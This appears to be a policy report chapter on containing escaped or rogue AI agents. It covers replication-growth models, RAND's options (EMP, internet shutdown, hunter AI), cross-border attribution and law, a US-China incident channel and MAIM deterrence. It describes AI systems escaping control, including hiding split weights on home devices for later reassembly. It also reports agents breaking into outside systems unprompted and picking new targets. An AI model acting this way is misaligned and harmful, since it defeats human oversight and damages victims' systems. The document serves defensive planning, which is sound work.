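A simple model shows how fast defenders would have to work. Suppose each running copy creates *r* new copies a day, while defenders remove a fraction *d* of the running copies each day. If there are *N₀* copies at the start, the number after *t* days is:

N(t) = N₀ · e^((r − d)t)

Here *e* is a constant, about 2.718. The example starts with 100 copies and *r* = 0.3, so every ten copies produce three more each day. In the last column of the table, the copies can reach only enough hardware to run 1,000 of them. The figures in this example are illustrative, not measurements of any real system.

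| Removed each day (*d*) | Copies after 30 days, unlimited hardware | Copies after 30 days, room for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 810,000 | 999 |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 300 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 53 |
| 0.5 | Fewer than one | Fewer than one |

With unlimited hardware, the number of copies would double every week even if defenders removed a fifth of them every day. At 2,000 copies, the system would be creating 600 more a day while defenders removed 400. By comparison, the FBI removed the PlugX malware from about 33 computers and networks a day on average, though its pace depended on how often infected machines contacted the server.

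Delay also makes the copies harder to remove. Defenders who could remove half the copies a day and started at once would get from 100 copies to fewer than one in about 23 days. If they waited ten days, they would face about 2,000 copies and need another 38 days. Gruetzemacher describes a short window after a system escapes in which it still depends on a few identifiable computers. A search would be most useful then.

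Limited hardware flattens the curve, because copies find it harder to get a free machine as the available ones fill up. If *K* is the number of copies the hardware can hold, the rate of change becomes:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − dN

While the removal rate *d* is smaller than the copying rate *r*, the number of copies settles at K(1 − d/r), where K is the number the available hardware can hold. With *d* = 0.2, *r* = 0.3 and room for 1,000 copies, that is about 333. Closing off half the hardware would only halve this number. A government could therefore limit the damage by controlling chips, but to end the incident it would also have to remove copies faster than they multiply.

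The model's estimate for the end of the search is optimistic, because the last few copies are usually the best hidden and the fraction that defenders find each day would probably fall. The model also counts only running copies. A stored copy needs a disk but no AI chips, and can sit unused for years. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that splits its weights among many people's home devices and leaves behind a small program that follows the news. When reports suggest that the authorities have relaxed, the program puts the system back together. The reassembled system would run very slowly.

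### An electromagnetic pulse

If removal failed everywhere, the remaining options would be drastic. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers three that the United States might use alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. Vermeer assumes that an AI system has spread around the world, or soon will, and is an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. The paper leaves out more local measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, which Vermeer thinks would probably be better if the targets were known.

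The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to ruin the computers the AI needs, or their power supply. Each explosion creates an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that produces sudden high voltages in wires and electronics on the ground. The field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, which would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy many small components.

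An electromagnetic pulse may not work. A metal-clad building without windows reduces the pulse's field about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. Modern electronics often have some defence against static shocks, which would also help them survive a pulse. Nobody can work out the overall effect without setting off a pulse.

The pulse from each explosion would also exceed three-quarters of the maximum field over only roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The atmosphere would need time to recover between explosions, and how much time is unknown.

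Long cables pick up the most energy from a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, so the electricity grid might be damaged more than the chips inside a well-built data centre. People would lose power, communications and the computers they needed to fight whatever was left of the AI. If the AI had backups or shielded machines, it could end up in a stronger position. The detonation would also look like the start of a nuclear war to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate before anybody could explain.

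### Shutting down the internet

A government might turn off the internet to try to stop an AI from copying itself to new machines and coordinating its existing copies. Vermeer examines three ways of doing this.

The internet consists of many separate networks that announce to each other the addresses they can reach. If the largest networks all withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need to control nearly all of those large networks simultaneously, and many belong to companies in other countries. Automatic systems might also treat the withdrawals as a fault and reverse them.

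The domain name system is an easier target. It translates names that people can remember into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Shutting down the root servers would probably make most lookups fail, but only after about a day, because other servers keep copies of the records. But people need the names much more than an AI does, because a capable system could save the numerical addresses in advance and carry on.

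A government could try to shut down the internet physically by disconnecting the buildings where networks exchange traffic and the undersea cables between continents. There are more than 1,000 such exchanges and 600 cables, active or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Much of the rest could still travel over satellites and large technology companies' private links, so Vermeer considers a complete physical shutdown impossible to achieve quickly enough to be useful.

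Any of these methods could interrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control and the systems that run power stations. The people fighting the AI would also lose their usual way to coordinate. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, which would still be on every machine it had reached. Gruetzemacher is a little more hopeful, because even a partial shutdown might slow the AI enough to be useful. It would still require a plan for finding the copies before anyone reconnected the networks.

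### AI that hunts AI

The last option is to release software that spreads the way the AI does. Vermeer describes two versions. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same computers and use up the processing power, leaving less for the AI. A "hunter/killer" would look for the AI on each machine and delete it.

Both versions would have to be good at breaking into computers and at adapting when the AI fought back. The government could give its hunter whole data centres, a large advantage over an AI running on whatever machines it could steal. But a hunter with enough freedom to beat a resourceful opponent might be too independent for its makers to control, and tight limits might make it lose. A built-in off switch would let people shut the hunter down, but the escaped AI might find the switch and use it first.

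The damage would depend on how well the software was built. Vermin that slowed every computer they reached would also slow hospital computers. A faulty hunter could delete legitimate software or become a second system that nobody could stop. A hunter would also break into computers around the world without their owners' permission, including in countries that might take this for an attack.

Vermeer thinks AI hunters are more likely to work than an internet shutdown or nuclear explosions, but stresses that they are highly speculative. The paper also suggests combining the three, with hunters first, a shutdown next and nuclear explosions only if everything else failed. Hunters would go first because they need the internet to reach their targets, and the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion could destroy the data centres they run on. Gruetzemacher would use hunters only after other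 measures had contained the AI, because hunters work too slowly to cut it off from the resources it needs to keep running.

### Costly to control or impossible

Gruetzemacher's framework uses a definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which people have lost control of an AI system if regaining control would be either "extremely costly" or "impossible". Which of the two applies determines what a government can usefully prepare.

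If regaining control would be extremely costly, the government needs a plan to contain the system, remove it and repair the damage. Gruetzemacher sorts the containment measures into three classes by how much essential infrastructure they affect, and lists separate measures for systems that resist and for accidents.

| Class | Against a system that resists | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular machines | Automatic stops within one organisation |
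| 1 | Disconnecting networks, denying computing power, acting with other countries | National emergency shutdowns of AI systems |
| 2 | Shutting down power and industry | Shutdowns across several countries at once |

As a rule of thumb, officials should move up to a stronger class of measures only when the harm from the AI is about as large as the harm those measures would cause. This rule is sensible but hard to apply, because officials would have to estimate both harms while the system was still spreading. Waiting for certainty is dangerous because, in the growth model's example with no removal, 100 copies become about 2,000 in ten days. By then, a problem that began in one data centre may be in hundreds.

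Officials can at least rehearse how they would respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

No response plan can help if regaining control is impossible, so the only useful work is to find and remove, in advance, the conditions that would make it impossible. For example, engineers could give every large power station a physical off switch that people control and nobody can override through a computer network. They could also build robots that stop working unless they regularly receive coded permission from equipment under human control. These measures rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a very intelligent system can't get around, so people don't have to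 outwit it.

Gruetzemacher also wants countries to become better at surviving the containment measures themselves. A leader who knows that a week without the internet would leave people without food or medicine may not order a shutdown until it is too late. Food stocks, backup power and paper-based systems for distributing medicine would make that decision easier. They might also deter an AI from trying to take over, if it could tell that people were able and willing to shut down the systems it relied on. Deterrence is speculative, because it assumes the AI would weigh its chances carefully and could be discouraged.

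An important gap in the framework is that, at the start of an incident, nobody may be able to tell whether control is costly or impossible to regain, or whether a system is resisting or just malfunctioning. Gruetzemacher leaves detection for later work and acknowledges that the boundaries between the classes are unclear. Officials would have to act as though they could regain control, because wrongly giving up would be the worse mistake.

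### How likely is any of this?

Sceptics think these scenarios distract from more ordinary dangers. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar hacking techniques than about an AI escaping human control. The known incidents of 2026 support the sceptics, since in all of them the agents stopped when the people running them switched them off. A large model is also hard to hide, because it needs expensive chips, a lot of electricity and somebody to pay for both. Vermeer's scenario assumes a system that can survive without people to maintain its hardware, and no such system is known to exist.

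One reply is that AI models have already surprised their developers. *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), describes this year's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. These cases show that agents can attack outsiders without being told to, but they don't show that agents could keep going after their developer shut them down.

Even in the sceptics' own example, where the AI isn't trying to escape, police would face much the same search as they would for one that was. A criminal could download a published model, rent chips in several countries under false names and use a hundred copies to steal passwords. The copies could use the stolen accounts to rent more chips. If police arrested the criminal, the copies would continue until somebody found them or the money ran out.

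The sceptics are probably right that governments should not spend much on planning nuclear explosions over data centres. But for very little money, a government could list the people to call at every large cloud provider and agree with them in advance on what evidence would justify closing an account. Vermeer likewise concludes that planning with others before a crisis could make faster and less destructive responses possible. Backup power and food stocks cost much more, but they would also be useful after a severe storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so a government could justify buying them even if it doubted the risk from rogue AI.

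## What if the system, its operator and its victims are in different countries?

Australia's government learned that an OpenAI agent had entered its health portal only when OpenAI chose to tell it. Australia had no power over the company's servers in the United States, and no American federal law required OpenAI to tell the US government, which could have warned Australia. Other countries could easily end up in the same position, because a few countries develop most of the leading models and people all over the world use them.

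### A hospital in Chile asks for help

Suppose an AI agent is deleting appointments from a Chilean hospital's computers. A company in Japan operates the agent, and a developer in California runs the model behind it. The hospital's staff can see only the network address of a rented server. Chile's national cyber agency can help them block that address, but the agent may come back from another, so someone abroad has to stop it.

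| Whom Chile asks | What it can get | Likely speed | Can they refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer or operator | A suspended account, saved logs | Minutes to days | Yes |
| American and Japanese cyber agencies | An introduction to the right people | Hours to days | Yes |
| Police contact points abroad | An order to preserve the logs | Days | Only on limited grounds |
| Foreign justice ministries | The logs themselves | Months | Only on limited grounds |
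| Foreign ministries | Political pressure on the companies | Unpredictable | Yes |

The developer can act fastest, but it has to check that the request is real, since a forged one would be an easy way to cut off a competitor's service. A call from CISA to confirm that the Chilean agency is genuine could save hours.

Police investigating across borders rely on the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty that Chile, Japan and the United States have joined but China and Russia have not. Each member must keep a contact point open around the clock, and can ask another member to have data preserved for at least 60 days. Obtaining the data usually requires a formal request for legal assistance. A 2013 review for President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. Britain and Australia have agreements that let their investigators send orders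 for evidence straight to American companies, but these orders can only obtain records, not stop an agent. The police also need a suspected crime, and they may not have one if nobody told the agent to break in.

Chile's remaining option is diplomacy. It could ask the US government to press the developer, but the US has no law designed for ordering a shutdown. Chile could also threaten to bar the developer from its market, but losing that market would matter little to a large company. The European Union would have more influence, because its market is much bigger and its AI Act applies to foreign developers that sell there.

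### Working out who is behind an attack

Security specialists use the term attribution for working out who carried out an attack. They trace the machines the intruder used, then compare its tools, habits and apparent motives with those of known groups. AI agents make each of these clues less reliable.

When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July, it described an intruder that worked from many short-lived sandboxes and kept moving its control channel between public services. The company suggested that the model might have been a commercial one that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safety rules, or a published one with no restrictions. Both suggestions assumed an attacker, but the break-in was the result of a developer's own test going wrong.

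The agents that attacked Taiwan's government that same month ran on two free software frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw, according to AI Central's *Agents Attack*. Anyone can download those frameworks, so their use doesn't show who ran the attack. After their first targets, the agents moved on to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. If OpenAI's agents had also ended up in the nuclear safety agency's systems that week, investigators would have had good reason to blame that intrusion on whoever was behind the other attacks.

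The choice of target is also a weaker clue than it used to be. Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) describes a session in which a model failed to exploit one flaw, judged the target to be of little value and looked for a better target without being asked.

Suppose investigators think there is an 80 per cent chance that a hostile state is behind an intrusion, and a 20 per cent chance that it is a runaway agent. Evidence of great speed and rented servers would not change those odds, because it fits both explanations equally well. But if the logs show the intruder hunting for the answers to an AI test, and a runaway agent is ten times as likely as a hostile state to do that, the chance that a hostile state is responsible falls to about 29 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why investigators need evidence that only the developer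 is likely to have.

### How a mistake could lead to retaliation

Suppose the United States and China are in a tense dispute over Taiwan. On Monday, an American developer's test agent gets into the control network of a Chinese power company, and the developer doesn't notice for a week. On Wednesday, Chinese investigators trace the traffic to American servers. States plant access in each other's power grids in case of war, so officials in Beijing conclude that the Americans are preparing for one. On Friday, Chinese hackers disable the computers of an American port. American officials don't know about the agent, so they see the attack as unprovoked and prepare a response.

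It could realistically take a victim a week to learn whose AI agents attacked it. Hugging Face took about that long, even though it and the company whose agents attacked it were both American and on speaking terms.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain why such a crisis might be hard to calm. Governments cannot count a rival's AI capabilities as they could count missiles, so each side may misjudge which is stronger. Fear of a first strike can also make them act quickly, even if the fear is unfounded. Automated retaliation would make this worse because it would leave no time for anyone to correct a mistake. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) warns of a "cyber dead hand", a system that retaliates without human input if its country's leaders are dead or cut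 off.

Governments have generally been slow to retaliate for cyberattacks. By early December, neither Britain nor Canada had publicly blamed anyone for the autumn's attacks. A single intrusion in calm times is unlikely to start a war.

In the example, a phone call from Washington to Beijing on Tuesday could have prevented the attack on the port, but only if the developer had noticed what its agent was doing and told Washington. Beijing would also have needed a reason to believe the call, because spies could use "it was our AI, by accident" as an excuse. The Americans would have had to send details that the Chinese could check against their own logs, such as the times of particular commands and the credentials the agent used. Matching details like these convinced OpenAI and Hugging Face that they were investigating the same incident.

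### A line between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

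The White House document does not name the agencies that will run the channel between Washington and Beijing or the kinds of incident it will cover, according to Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that the two sides discussed uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed about when to use the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested notifying the other country when an agent gets into its systems without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to cover only serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would keep the number of calls down, which matters because companies and researchers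 are investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour by AI models, according to a report cited in The Straits Times' *Spate of rogue AI hacking points to lack of tech oversight*. But it would exclude the agent in the power company's network, which had not yet damaged anything. A sensible compromise would be to report any intrusion into critical infrastructure, even if it causes no harm.

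Triolo also said both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise the officials on the line would have little to tell each other.

Hotlines have a mixed record. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on a direct line for cyber incidents that either side might mistake for an attack. But in February 2023, when the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the US and China need to get used to talking before a crisis begins. A monthly test call about minor incidents would be an easy way to start.

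### When a state acts on foreign servers

If nobody abroad helps, the Chilean government might want to break into the server and stop the agent. The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force between states except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Deleting a program from one server would rarely count as force, but governments have published conflicting views on whether it violates the other country's sovereignty.

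| Position | Entering a foreign server without consent | A state's duty to stop attacks from its territory |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Unlawful if it coerces another state; no separate rule on sovereignty | Not yet a binding rule |
| United States | Not automatically unlawful; depends on the circumstances | Not established as a general obligation |
| France | May breach sovereignty, even without damage | Binding |
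| African Union | Unlawful | Binding |

So British officials could delete an agent from a server in Paris and believe they had obeyed the law, while France regarded the same act as a violation.

International law also allows a victim state to take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts meant to make another state stop breaking the law. They are lawful only against a state responsible for the original wrong. A private company's actions generally count as its government's only if the government instructed, directed or controlled them. The US government did none of this with the agents that entered the Australian portal, so Australia could not lawfully have hacked American government systems in response. A country that accepts the duty in the last column could argue that a government that knew about an attack and did nothing was responsible for that failure. A state that retaliates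 against the wrong country breaks the law itself, even if it made an honest mistake.

The plea of necessity might be better suited to a runaway agent because it doesn't require anyone to be at fault. A state can invoke it when breaking a rule is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and doing so wouldn't seriously harm another country's essential interests. Chile would have a poor case if it had never called the server's country, but it might have a good one if it had called, nobody had answered, and the agent was about to disable life support.

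Consent avoids these arguments, as when French police gave the FBI's investigators a way to remove PlugX. Governments may also tolerate a narrow clean-up without consent. In 2021 German police used captured servers to send a program that removed the Emotet malware from computers in many countries, with little public objection. An operation that disabled part of a foreign data centre would probably meet much stronger objections.

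### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists want states to threaten exactly that. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue as follows:

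1. A state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could invent weapons that its rivals could not match. It might even find their nuclear submarines or shoot down their missiles.
2. Rivals are in danger whether or not that state keeps control of its AI. If it does, it can dominate them. If it doesn't, the AI threatens everybody.
3. Rivals can sabotage the project, because it depends on huge, visible data centres and on companies with weak security.
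4. Protecting the project would be slow and expensive. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and still be open to hackers and disloyal staff.
5. A state should therefore expect rivals to disable any attempt to race ahead, and has good reason not to try.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. But MAIM involves attacking first, before a rival's project succeeds. States would begin by spying, then secretly sabotage training runs. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and only then consider missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree on the order of these steps in advance, build data centres far from cities, and let each other inspect them.

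A state has to detect a rival's dangerous AI project to stop it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that detection is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what its chips are training, and a better training method may take only a few sentences to describe. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM would at least push states towards inspections. This is a fair defence of inspections, but it doesn't show that threatening sabotage would be safe before inspections exist.

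Critics also object that MAIM has no clear threshold, because an AI project becomes dangerous gradually, unlike a nuclear explosion, which is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states should act when AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. They add that vague thresholds can work too, since nobody knows exactly which cyberattack on the power grid would bring American retaliation, and no rival has tested this. David Abecassis, one of the critics, fears that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections estimate that this would take months to years.

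Their threshold looks less clear now than in 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute said in November 2026 that AI improving itself without people had come "a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If people's role in the research shrinks gradually, rivals may never agree on when it ended.

The most serious danger is escalation. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. They also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, since a state would lose the same thing by stopping its project as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression, and that gradually stronger measures give both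 sides time to negotiate. A determined state would also have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because a project can fail without its owner knowing who was responsible. I think the incidents of 2026 count against this. Agents took control of servers inside OpenAI's own network. A company with a ruined training run might blame a foreign state for something its own agents had done. If an escaped agent damaged a foreign data centre, the damage could also look like the start of a sabotage campaign. Current law would not help justify a response, since building a powerful model is not an armed attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect those norms to change as governments understand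 the danger.

MAIM also conflicts with protecting model weights. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that supporters of mutual sabotage should not want developers to reach the highest security level, SL5, because rivals need to be able to observe the developers' work. Hendrycks and colleagues still want to keep weights away from terrorists. Something like SL3 might meet both aims by stopping criminals but not the best state hackers, though those states could then also steal the weights.

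Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then carry out sabotage that delayed the project by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. These are personal guesses, but even someone who thinks each step is likely should doubt that all three would happen.

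Some RAND researchers prefer policies that make a rival's lead less frightening. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) put resilience first. A country that can survive an AI-powered attack has less reason to strike early. Resilience also helps against accidents, while the threat of sabotage does nothing to repair the damage they cause.

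### The Manchester Compact and access to American models

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants members to sign a "Manchester Compact" at a summit that November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should benefit from the technology.

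Quick reporting would help countries in Australia's position if developers had to tell foreign victims as well as their own governments. The compact has no agreed text yet. The AI Security Institute is due to publish technical standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Canada's prime minister has welcomed the plan, but President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation in September as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An agreement without the United States would not bind the country where most of the leading developers are.

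Britain's influence depends partly on its institute's early access to new models. That same month, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1.

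The delay makes sense for the United States, since a list of a model's hacking abilities is sensitive. But while an ally waits, its defenders may face a model they have never examined. In October the British AI minister said the government had worked with the White House to keep Britain's access, according to TechRadar. The arrangement is still voluntary, and Washington could ask for another delay.

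### What China has said about losing control

China's leaders have talked about control more readily than Trump has. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi then said at the White House that AI's development must stay "always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In November 2024, Xi agreed with President Biden that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China was also one of 28 countries that agreed to work together on AI risks at Britain's first AI safety summit in 2023, as Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reports.

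None of these statements commits China to telling another country about an escaped agent. But because Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, the Chinese government might learn of an escape sooner than the US government would.
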